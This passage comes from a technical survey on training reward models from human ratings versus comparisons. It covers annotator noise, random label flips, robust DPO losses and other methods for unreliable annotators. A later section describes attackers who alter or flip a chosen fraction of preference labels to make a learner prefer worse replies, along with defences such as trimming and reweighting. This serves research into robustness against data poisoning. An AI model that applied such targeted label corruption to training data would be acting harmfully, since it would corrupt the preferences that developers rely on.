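Coarse ratings can still be useful alongside comparisons. In one simulation with yes-or-no answers, Fageot and colleagues used ratings to find promising items, then used the rest of the budget mostly to compare those. Their accuracy score, which gave most weight to the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with a mix at the largest budget, even though each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. Any split that gave each method at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. Goldberger and Rudi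 recommend a similar order, because comparing randomly chosen items early on wastes many answers on poor candidates.

#### People with different scales

The biased BTL model also gives everyone the same h̄. Suppose each person adds a personal shift to all their ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across people, and each rating also has ordinary noise with the same standard deviation. If every rating comes from a different person, the shift doubles both the variance and the number of ratings needed. In a comparison, the same person judges both replies, so the shift cancels. This would make comparisons look less noisy, but the shift would also cancel if one person rated both replies and the learner subtracted one rating from the other.

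Ratings can still be useful when personal scales are more complicated. Suppose two reviewers are randomly assigned one paper each. Each reviewer's ranking then contains a single paper, so a learner that uses only rankings has to guess which paper is better. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* proves that a learner can do better than guessing by choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the difference in scores.

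In the earlier example of a squaring and a square-root reviewer, with papers worth 0.6 and 0.5, the worse paper scores higher by 0.35 if the squaring reviewer gets the better one. If the assignment is reversed, the better paper scores higher by 0.52. Because the difference is larger when the better paper scores higher, a learner that trusts large differences more is right slightly more than half the time (52% for one simple version of this rule).

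That result assumes that each person's scores agree with how they would rank the same items. According to the paper, this assumption may fail when crowd workers spend little time on each question, and rankings are then often easier and faster to give. Like Theorem 5, the result shows how well ratings can work when people judge equally well in both formats.

#### How firm is the premise?

The success of InstructGPT shows that developers can train a good model with comparisons, but not that ratings from the same annotators would have produced a worse one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found little existing evidence on matched data that reward models trained on comparisons were better or worse than those trained on ratings, mainly because existing datasets contained only one kind of feedback and the formats were incompatible. The paper introduced an Nvidia dataset that added comparisons to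 an existing set of ratings so that researchers could test the two directly, and it proposed a way to combine them.

Results from other fields are mixed. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on Atari games where neither learning from comparisons nor regression on scores was consistently better. They also cite work on mathematical reasoning where a program estimated the value of each step by search. Training on pairs of high-value and low-value steps gave better accuracy than regression on the values. The pairs came from the same estimates, so the gain cannot be due to people being less biased when they compare than when they rate. Comparisons may therefore succeed partly because of how learners use the data.

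A more direct test of the inference would collect both ratings and comparisons of the same replies. If people compare the same biased rewards that they express in ratings, then log(p/(1 − p)) divided by the rated gap should equal β for every pair. If they rate on the squared scale but compare true rewards, this ratio would be 0.71β for the Great Wall question and 2β for the limericks. Lower noise alone would raise β equally for all pairs, so variation between pairs would suggest different biases, although it could also mean that the logistic curve is the wrong link function.

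The 2020 image-quality data described earlier come close to this test. Scores from ratings and scores from comparisons had an almost linear relationship, so there is little sign that comparing removed a distortion that rating had introduced. A distortion shared by both methods would not show up in this relationship, so finding out which method is more accurate requires questions with known answers.

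## Whether people compare more accurately than they rate

The theoretical case for comparisons assumes that people make fewer errors when they compare two items than when they rate each one. In their 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned to rate or compare.

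Raters gave each item a number, such as the distance between two cities. Shah and colleagues then turned these numbers into orderings, so guessing 300 miles for one pair of cities and 500 for the next counted as judging the second pair farther apart. They counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
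| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so their error figures measure how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing produced lower error than rating in every task, by 2 points for taglines and up to 29 for distances. With about 50 people per group, the smallest gap could be due to chance.

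The times are for whole tasks, so they may overstate how much faster comparing is. If each of the ten photographs appeared in one pair, people made five comparisons in 31 seconds and ten age guesses in 70, or about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per guess.

### Why comparisons can beat ratings

The data processing inequality, a rule of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about the thing measured. Turning ratings into orderings is one kind of processing, so it may seem that comparisons can never be more accurate than ratings.

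If people compared two items by silently rating both and reporting which rating was higher, the rule would apply and the two error columns would be about equal. The columns differ, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way. For example, someone can see that one circle is larger than another without estimating what fraction of its box either one fills. Such a comparison is a new observation, so the rule does not apply.

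Both numbers in a converted ordering come from the same person, so order-preserving bias alone cannot swap two items. However, the error rates don't show how much of the error is noise and how much is order-reversing bias. An error rate of 46% could mean that everyone was nearly guessing on every pair, or that almost everyone got the same half of the pairs wrong.

### What a lower error rate is worth

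Converting ratings to orderings discards their magnitudes, which the learner could use. With many items, small gaps and Gaussian noise, a comparison is worth as much as a rating only if its noise is about 20% lower than the noise in the difference between two ratings. If ratings put a pair in the wrong order 40% of the time, comparisons must do so less than about 37.5% of the time to be worth more per answer. The two-point gap for taglines is too small for that.

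Shah and colleagues also tested the methods with the magnitudes left in. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five people from each group, estimated every item's value from their answers, and rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
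| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

On spelling, ratings estimated the values as well as comparisons did, even though ratings had a higher error rate. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks, and the order matters more than the values for choosing an action.

The piano task suggests that not all of the error in ratings is ordinary noise. Averaging five people's ratings still left about 35% of pairs in the wrong order (a rank correlation of 0.304), while a single person got 31% of consecutive pairs wrong. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, averaging five people should have reduced the error rate to below 20%. People may share misconceptions about pitch, which would be bias, or a few wild guesses may dominate the averages, which would be heavy-tailed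 noise. The error rate for comparisons did not fall with five people either (20% for one person and 24% for five), but those estimates also cover pairs that nobody compared directly.

### Experts judging paintings

Many people on Mechanical Turk were guessing at things they knew little about. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each panel of five experts rated the 50 paintings in its category from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

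The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they were based on comparisons than on ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But for each quality, an expert's ranking used 612 comparisons or only 50 ratings, so the larger amount of comparison data could explain some of the difference.

A fairer test converts the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared and 28.7% when they rated. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. Comparisons had the higher kappa in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

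Two features of the design may have favored comparisons over ratings. The experts always gave their ratings first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. The rating scale also had only five levels, so at least 18% of all pairs among the 50 paintings had to get the same rating.

The experts used the scale very differently, although they had all seen reference paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The expert at 81% must have given the same score to both paintings in at least about a third of pairs. Some of the spread may come from the paintings, because the three panels judged different ones. The rest is largely order-preserving bias that varies from person to person.

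None of these figures measures accuracy, because the paintings have no true scores. They also don't show that comparisons are the better use of an expert's time. All the ratings together took about 7 hours, and all the comparisons about 108. One expert's ratings took about half an hour and produced rankings that correlated with the full panel's at 0.791 on average. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and reached 0.860 with the panel's comparison rankings. Three experts' ratings took under an hour and a half and reached 0.910, though three members of a panel of five naturally resemble the whole panel more than one does.

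### Judging language model replies

Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, ran a randomized test on text from language models. Crowd workers judged how well answers to vaccine worries connected with an opinion the reader held. Some scored single answers from 1 to 5, while others compared two answers, with ties allowed. Agreement was 57.3% for comparisons and 44.2% for scores.

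Different tie rates explain roughly half of this 13-point gap. Ties made up 8.5% of pairs under comparison and 19.5% under scoring, and people answering at random with those tie rates would agree on about 43% and 36% of pairs, respectively. The choice of annotators mattered at least as much as the method. When Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the most accurate 8% of workers, at higher pay, agreement on comparisons rose to 73.2%.

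People can agree and still be wrong, so a test of accuracy needs items whose order of quality is known. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such items by instructing Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality. The 51 lawyers in the study alternated between comparing documents and scoring them against an expert's checklist. Comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and checklist scores matched it 54.2% of the time. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median checklist took 4.7 minutes.

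However, the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the worse document in some pairs to reverse which was longer, then asked lawyers to compare them again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, close to the figure for checklists. This adjustment may be too large, because a thorough legal analysis often needs more space, and length may have helped the checklist scores too. The experiment also tests one set of checklists, not the single overall rating that the theory describes.

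Yang and colleagues note that checklists can still show why one document is better, which a comparison does not. For machine translation, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking translations side by side costs about a third less than marking the errors in each one, but it too gives less detail.

Ratings are very consistent in some settings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model replies, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. If the ratings are roughly Gaussian, single ratings would put a random pair of replies in the wrong order only about 6% of the time. Such a high correlation probably also requires replies that differ widely in quality. By contrast, in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators with detailed scoring criteria differed by more than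 two points on 17.1% of replies. Results for ratings therefore differ from each other by more than the typical gap between ratings and comparisons.

### Measuring noise directly

The cleanest way to measure noise is to ask the same person the same question twice, because a fixed bias would produce the same answer both times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of model replies after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, as expected if noise matters more when the gap between replies is small.

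If a person's answers vary independently around a usual choice, a repeat rate of 68% means a single label matches that choice about 80% of the time. With only 75 cases, the true repeat rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. The painting experts were more consistent, giving the same answer in 78% to 93% of repeated comparisons, but those repeats came within the same phase of the study.

Ratings can be stable too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of replies on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again. Depending on the kind of similarity, they gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, and no score changed by more than one point. These results don't show that ratings are less noisy than comparisons, because the study measured similarity rather than quality, and a one-point change can reorder two close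 items.

Agreement rates between different people reflect both noise and lasting differences of opinion. In *HREF* (2024), agreement on comparisons of model replies averaged 67.0%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more on law than on the arts. These figures are close to the 68% rate at which people agreed with themselves, so noise might account for much of the disagreement, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

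How a study treats ties can greatly change how much agreement it finds. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators choose between pairs of replies and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly replaced the chosen reply with the rejected one, and the annotators failed to notice 91% of the time. This makes people's explanations weak evidence that their labels are right. It does not measure how often the labels are wrong, because the annotators made their choices before the swap. Wu did not run the same test with ratings, so the result doesn't show whether people compare more accurately than they rate.

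### Position and length

If people tend to pick the first reply they see, showing the replies in random order turns that tendency into noise. Human annotators may have little of this bias. In data analysed in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time, while one language model acting as a judge chose it over 60% of the time. Model judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) more often favoured the first reply. They picked the first position whichever order the replies were shown in for 15.0% of comparisons, and the second position for 4.2%.

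Showing replies in random order doesn't remove a preference for long ones, because a reply's length stays the same wherever it appears. If people reward length itself, this preference is a bias, and it can make them rank the worse reply higher when it outweighs the gap in quality.

The size of the effect varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as modest, and *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected replies. For clinical questions, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety criteria. The people comparing may have valued something other than safety, but if safety is the true reward, ratings against explicit criteria contain information here that comparisons miss.

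### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Bansal and colleagues also collected human ratings and comparisons of the same replies. Across 500 pairs, the two methods gave the same result 40.6% of the time. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14%, the methods produced opposite winners.

The conflict between ratings and comparisons is no larger than the usual disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's answers on comparisons with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives 63%, so noise could explain most of the conflict.

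Bansal and colleagues suggest instead that people attend to different qualities when they rate and when they compare. Their evidence is unclear because, according to their abstract, people rate dense replies higher, but in one of their examples raters marked down a dense reply that people preferred when comparing replies.

Some developers collect ratings and comparisons together. According to Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on one of the company's language models, annotators score each reply from 1 to 5 before saying which they prefer. The scores may influence the comparison, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is accurate.

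How good a trained model appears also depends on whether people rate its replies or compare them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 replies. When people compared the selected replies with those of a reference model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were about 4 points for comparisons and 5 for ratings. Training on comparisons had a clear advantage only when people also judged the replies by comparing them. This weakens Ji and colleagues' argument that the practical success of comparisons shows they are less biased, because developers often measure that success with comparisons.

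## Wrong labels: random flips and persistent deviations

Under the BTL model, people sometimes choose the worse reply, and the guarantees already allow for this. A flip is an additional error, in which a misclick or a lapse of attention reverses the choice a person would have made. In the simplest model, every label has the same probability ε < 1/2 of being flipped.

### How flips shrink a gap

If people would choose the better reply with probability p, its recorded share of wins is

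(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

The better reply still wins most of the time, but flips multiply its margin over one half by 1 − 2ε. For close pairs, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of this margin, so flips multiply that number by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table gives direct calculations for the plain BTL model.

| Flip rate | Recorded wins for a reply ahead by 1 | Comparisons needed for close pairs, relative to no flips | Estimate of a true gap of 1 if the learner ignores flips |
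|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 68% | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.8 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 59% | 6.25 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 55% | 25 | 0.19 |

Random flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by more for clear pairs than for close ones. When one reply is ahead by 5, one comparison is enough without flips, but seven are needed at a flip rate of 20%.

Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, no reply can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons in the long run, so a learner that ignores flips never estimates a gap above log 4, or about 1.39. It estimates a gap of 1 as 0.57 and a gap of 5 as 1.36.

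This uneven shrinkage can make a learner choose the wrong reply even with unlimited data. Suppose A is better than D by 3, B is better than C by 1.25, and C is better than D by 1.25, so A is better than B by 0.5. If people compare only those three pairs and 20% of the labels flip, a fit that ignores the flips places A 1.22 above D and B 1.38 above D, so the learner picks B. Comparing A and B directly or correcting for the flips would avoid the mistake.

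Real flip rates are hard to measure because ordinary BTL choices sometimes favor the worse reply too. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of labels in common preference datasets are wrong, but these figures may include such choices. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of labels drawn from the BTL model differed from the noiseless labels, without any added flips. A developer could separate the two kinds of error by looking at pairs with an obvious winner, where nearly every wrong label must be a flip.

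### A loss that corrects for flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects for flipped labels in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes the probability that the trained model gives a reply, divides it by the probability that a reference model gives the same reply, and treats the logarithm of this ratio as the reply's reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each question. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under these rewards.

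Let g be the fitted gap in favor of the recorded winner. The ordinary loss is ℓ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), and the corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ(g) − εℓ(−g)) / (1 − 2ε).

The average of the corrected loss over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. For example, if the fitted gap is 1 in favor of the true choice, the ordinary loss is 0.31. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is intact and 1.65 when it has flipped, so its weighted average is also 0.31.

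Because ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g) + g, the corrected loss simplifies to ℓ(g) − εg/(1 − 2ε). The extra term strengthens the gradient toward each label's recorded winner by a constant amount. For flipped labels this is the wrong direction, but unflipped labels outnumber them.

An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g). This makes the learner less confident in each label, but it further shrinks the estimated gap, which the flips have already shrunk. At a flip rate of 20%, it estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.34, which is worse than ignoring the flips.

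A learner could also include ε in the choice probabilities and maximize the resulting likelihood. With enough data, the corresponding loss still has its minimum at the true gap, although Chowdhury and colleagues object that it is a biased estimate of the clean loss. Non-convexity is the real drawback, because it means training can get stuck.

The guarantee for the corrected loss covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features, up to normalization. If the data vary in every direction of the features, the suboptimality is at most on the order of

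(1 / (γ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

with further factors for coverage and for the strength of the penalty on leaving the reference model. As before, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. Keeping the bound fixed therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, as in the simple calculation. Without full coverage, the bound gains a term that shrinks only like n^(−1/4). For neural networks, the bound on the error in the parameters does not shrink to zero at all.

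*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improves the n^(−1/4) rate to n^(−1/2), again for policies linear in known features.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrected loss by training a model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the resulting reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as for ordinary DPO on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO scored 0.83. The corrected loss used the true flip rate, and the comparisons excluded pairs with nearly equal classifier scores.

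### When the flip rate is unknown or uneven

The theory assumes that the learner knows ε. For a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 10% to 40% and got the best accuracy with 10%. The corrected loss then improved the model's win rate by 24%, compared with 22% for ordinary DPO. With a larger model, the gains were 51% and 46%.

Assuming too high a flip rate can make the learner badly overestimate the gap between two replies. If the true rate is 10% and the learner assumes 20%, it estimates a gap of 1 as 1.44. When the gap is 2.5, the better reply wins 84% of the recorded comparisons, but the highest win rate possible under the assumed flip rate is 80%. The corrected loss then keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, so only a limit on the size of the parameters stops the gap from growing indefinitely.

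When a system flips labels on purpose to protect annotators' privacy, the flip rate is known exactly. Zhou and colleagues study this technique, called randomized response. At a privacy parameter of 1, a common setting, it flips about 27% of labels, so learning takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons.

Flip rates can also differ between pairs, or depend on which reply the person really prefers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) models both possibilities. Unequal rates can reverse the order of two replies. If 30% of choices for the better reply flip but choices for the worse one never do, a reply that people prefer 70% of the time wins only 49% of the recorded comparisons. Under the plain BTL model, these flips reverse the order of any two replies whose rewards differ by less than about 0.92, and collecting more data does not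 fix this.

Some newer methods try to identify individual wrong labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight from 0 to 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 1/2 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. The method starts from ordinary DPO, lowers the weights of labels that strongly contradict the fitted model, and refits. In their language-model experiment, the win rate did not fall as they raised the share of flipped training labels from 10% to 30%.

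Luo and colleagues also prove that if a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, even a learner that knows the true gap g misjudges which it is with probability 1/(1 + e^|g|), or 27% for a gap of 1. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 labels. Their proof that the method finds the right policy direction assumes that gaps grow faster than log n, so people must become more decisive as data accumulate. However, the corrected loss learns a good policy without identifying any flips.

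### Labels changed by choice

An attacker, or a faulty process that acts like one, can change the labels that matter most. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows an attacker to inspect the dataset and alter a fraction α of the comparisons in any way, including the descriptions of the options.

Changing even a small fraction of the labels can reverse a fairly large gap. In the chatbot example with β = 1, the better egg reply wins 62% of its comparisons. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels would lower that to 61%. But if the three questions have equal numbers of labels, an attacker who can change 5% of all labels can change 15% of those on the egg question. The better reply then wins only 47%, the learner chooses the worse one, and suboptimality stays at about 0.17 however large the dataset becomes.

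Mandal and colleagues limit this damage by fitting a reward, setting aside the fraction α of comparisons that it explains worst, refitting, and repeating. When coverage is incomplete, they then build a set of plausible rewards that is large enough to allow for the corruption, and choose a policy pessimistically. For most of their results, the loss has the form

g(α) + c/√n,

where g(α) is an error that more data do not remove. If the comparisons vary in every direction of the features, this floor is nearly proportional to α. Under weaker coverage conditions, it is on the order of √α or α^(1/4), depending on the condition. With 1% of the data corrupted, and ignoring constants, these floors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the results were suboptimal or had gaps in their proofs. The current text of the paper dates from July 2026, after that criticism.

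Setting labels aside can also remove correct ones, because a genuine upset, in which the worse reply wins, looks just like a corrupted label. Suppose a dataset contains only comparisons of a single pair of replies, and the better reply wins 99.3% of them. Removing the 1% of labels that fit worst then removes every upset, and the fitted gap between the two replies grows until it reaches the learner's limit.

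Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, score each pair by how much damage flipping its label could do, without guessing which labels are wrong. Flipping a label adds g to its loss or subtracts g from it. When the policy is linear in known features, this changes the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training, so the learner can calculate the scores beforehand. One version of the method removes as many of the highest-scoring pairs as the attacker could flip, and a softer version gives them less weight.

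The guarantee compares training on the attacked data with ordinary DPO on clean data. It separates the effect of the flips that remain from the bias caused by discarding good pairs. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains up to 500 flips, and 500 pairs have a score of 1 while the rest have a score of 0.1. Without any defense, the flips can shift the gradient by up to 0.05. Removing the 500 high-scoring pairs cuts this to about 0.005, but the paper's general formula allows the removal to add a bias of up to 0.055, so the total bound is 0.06, which is worse than the 0.05 bound with no defense.

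The same is true for any set of scores. The general formula always includes the full undefended bound plus two further terms, so it cannot prove that trimming helps. Trimming does help if the model would have learned much the same from the removed pairs as from the others, because the actual bias is then small. In the experiments, trimming worked best when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring pairs. It also requires the learner to know an upper limit on the number of flips.

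Zhou and colleagues prove that deliberate corruption is harder to handle when it comes after the random flips that protect privacy than when it comes before. A flip rate of 27% shrinks every margin, so the learner must multiply the margins by about 2.2 to correct them. If an attacker shifts a win rate by 5 points, the error after this correction is still 5 points when the shift came before the flips, but about 11 points when it came after.

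### A budget for persistent deviations

Deviations from the true preference probabilities can be deliberate, but they can also come from misleading instructions, uneven expertise or a biased automated judge. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total deviation without assuming a cause.

Their learner works online for K episodes. In each one, it runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources each say which outcome is better. An ideal source would prefer the learner's outcome with probability p*ₖ, which depends on the true rewards. Source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ instead. For every source, the deviations must satisfy

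|p₁ᵐ − p*₁| + … + |p_Kᵐ − p*_K| ≤ ω.

The deviations can depend on everything that has happened so far, but the sources' answers must be independent given the two outcomes. Regret is the total shortfall, over all episodes, in the learner's chance of beating the reference policy according to the ideal source. It is at most K.

If the learner knows how its actions affect what happens next, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most on the order of

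√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithms and the number of features. The first term is the usual cost of random answers, which falls as more sources judge each episode. The second is the cost of the deviations, and extra sources do not reduce it. No algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of the two terms, again up to constants and logarithms.

A simple example shows why the second term is unavoidable. One of two actions is more likely than the other to beat the reference, by ω/K, but the sources answer at random whichever action the learner takes. They deviate by ω/K each time the learner takes the better action, so their total deviation never exceeds ω. Since their answers contain no information about which action is better, the learner can only guess, and its expected regret is about ω/2 in at least one of the two possible cases.

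A learner that treats the labels as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a problem on which a standard optimistic method has regret of at least order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. The method favors actions that might turn out to be good, and its margins of uncertainty cover only random noise. A few misleading answers can therefore push its estimate too far from the truth, and it then keeps choosing the wrong actions. Their algorithm gives less weight to episodes whose outcome it was very uncertain about, because a deviation there could move the estimate most.

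The table compares the two results for K = 10,000 and M = 4, with all constants set to 1.

| Total deviation per source (ω) | Average deviation per episode | Regret bound, √(K/M) + ω | Worst case when the learner ignores deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 points | 60 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 point | 150 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 1,050 | 10,000 |

At ω = 100, the bound is 150, or 0.015 per episode, while a learner that ignores the deviations can have regret as large as K. Increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 lowers the bound only from 150 to 110. If the learner must also discover how its actions affect later situations, the bound gains a term that grows like √K regardless of the number of sources, because the learner still sees only one course of events per episode.

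The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which is 50 in this example. If the true total is 100, that default is too low and the guarantee no longer applies.

The budget is also a strong assumption. For average regret to approach zero, ω must grow more slowly than K, so the typical deviation must shrink over time. A constant bias of 5 percentage points adds up to 500 over 10,000 episodes and 5,000 over 100,000, so the bound on average regret never drops below about 0.05, however long the learner runs.

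That floor is a worst case, and some persistent deviations are harmless. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse limerick and people compare on the squared scale. Each comparison with the better limerick then deviates by about 1.2 points, which adds up to 125 over 10,000 episodes. The full amount counts toward the budget, even though the bias keeps the limericks in the right order.

### Learning who is reliable

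If several annotators judge overlapping sets of items, the learner can estimate which of them are reliable and give their answers more weight. Suppose half the annotators follow the BTL model and the other half answer at random. Pooling all the answers halves the margin, so a close pair needs four times as many comparisons as it would if everyone followed the model. A learner that could identify and ignore the random half would need only twice as many.

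*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each worker s a separate inverse temperature βₛ in the BTL formula. It ranges from 1, for a worker who follows the plain BTL model, to −1, for one who systematically prefers the worse item. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards using the current βₛ values and estimating the βₛ values using the current rewards. An older model, Crowd-BT, instead gives each worker a separate flip rate. As the reward gap between two items grows, a worker with a low but positive βₛ becomes accurate, but a worker with a fixed flip rate does not.

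Both models assume that everyone judges by the same underlying reward and that a worker is equally reliable on all items. Someone who judges code well and poetry badly violates the second assumption. If most workers share a misconception, the few who get the answer right will look unreliable.

The learner also cannot tell from the comparisons alone which workers are right. Changing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the choice probabilities the same, but it reverses the ranking and turns every reliable worker into an adversary. The learner therefore needs outside information, such as a few questions with known answers or an assumption that most workers are honest.

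The theory requires comparisons on the order of the number of workers times the number of items, far more than real datasets contain. In a test where people judged ages from photographs, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 comparisons of 9,150 faces. The product of workers and items is about 37 million, or 150 times the number of comparisons.

On that dataset, modelling reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%, but its creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the photograph data. When 44% of the workers were spammers, the plain BTL fit became much worse, while methods that estimated reliability did not.

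### The same number of wrong labels

The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage unless the learner knows how they arose. For a learner that chooses its own pairs, *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) bounds regret by a multiple of √T + C + D, where T is the number of rounds, C limits how many labels an adversary changes, and D measures delays in feedback. Random flips at a rate of 20% would change about 2,000 of 10,000 labels, so the bound would be as large as if an attacker had chosen which 2,000 labels to change.

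If people choose the better of two replies 73% of the time, flipping each label independently with 30% probability lowers that reply's recorded share of wins to 59%. The learner then needs about 77 comparisons, instead of 11, to identify the better reply with 95% probability. If 30% of the labels change but every change favors the worse reply, the better one wins only 43% of the recorded comparisons, and the learner becomes more confident in the wrong choice as it collects more of them.

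## Distorted rewards and wrong models of choice

Even with clean labels and unlimited data, a learner can recover the wrong rewards. Under the biased BTL model, people's choices depend only on gaps in h̄(r), so fitting the BTL model recovers h̄(r) plus an unknown constant in each context. This leaves the best action in each context unchanged but distorts the gaps between rewards. In the chatbot example, the egg gap is five times the limerick gap, or 13 times on the squared scale.

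A policy that handles each context separately needs only the order of the actions. The sizes of the gaps between their rewards matter when a policy must trade off one context against another, or when it takes better actions more often without always taking the best one.

### One choice for several contexts

Suppose a clinic has two drugs, a and b, and two equally common kinds of patient that it cannot tell apart. It must give everyone the same drug.

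| | First kind of patient | Second kind of patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of a | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| True reward of b | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Squared reward of a | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Squared reward of b | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.425 |

Choosing a gains 0.3 for the first kind of patient and loses 0.4 for the second, so the clinic should choose b. On the squared scale, the gain becomes 0.51 and the loss 0.32. A learner that fits comparisons made on that scale therefore chooses a and loses 0.05 per patient on average, however much data it has. The bias keeps the drugs in the right order for each kind of patient but changes the trade-off between the two kinds. If the clinic could tell the patients apart, it would give each kind the better drug and average 0.8, with or without the bias.

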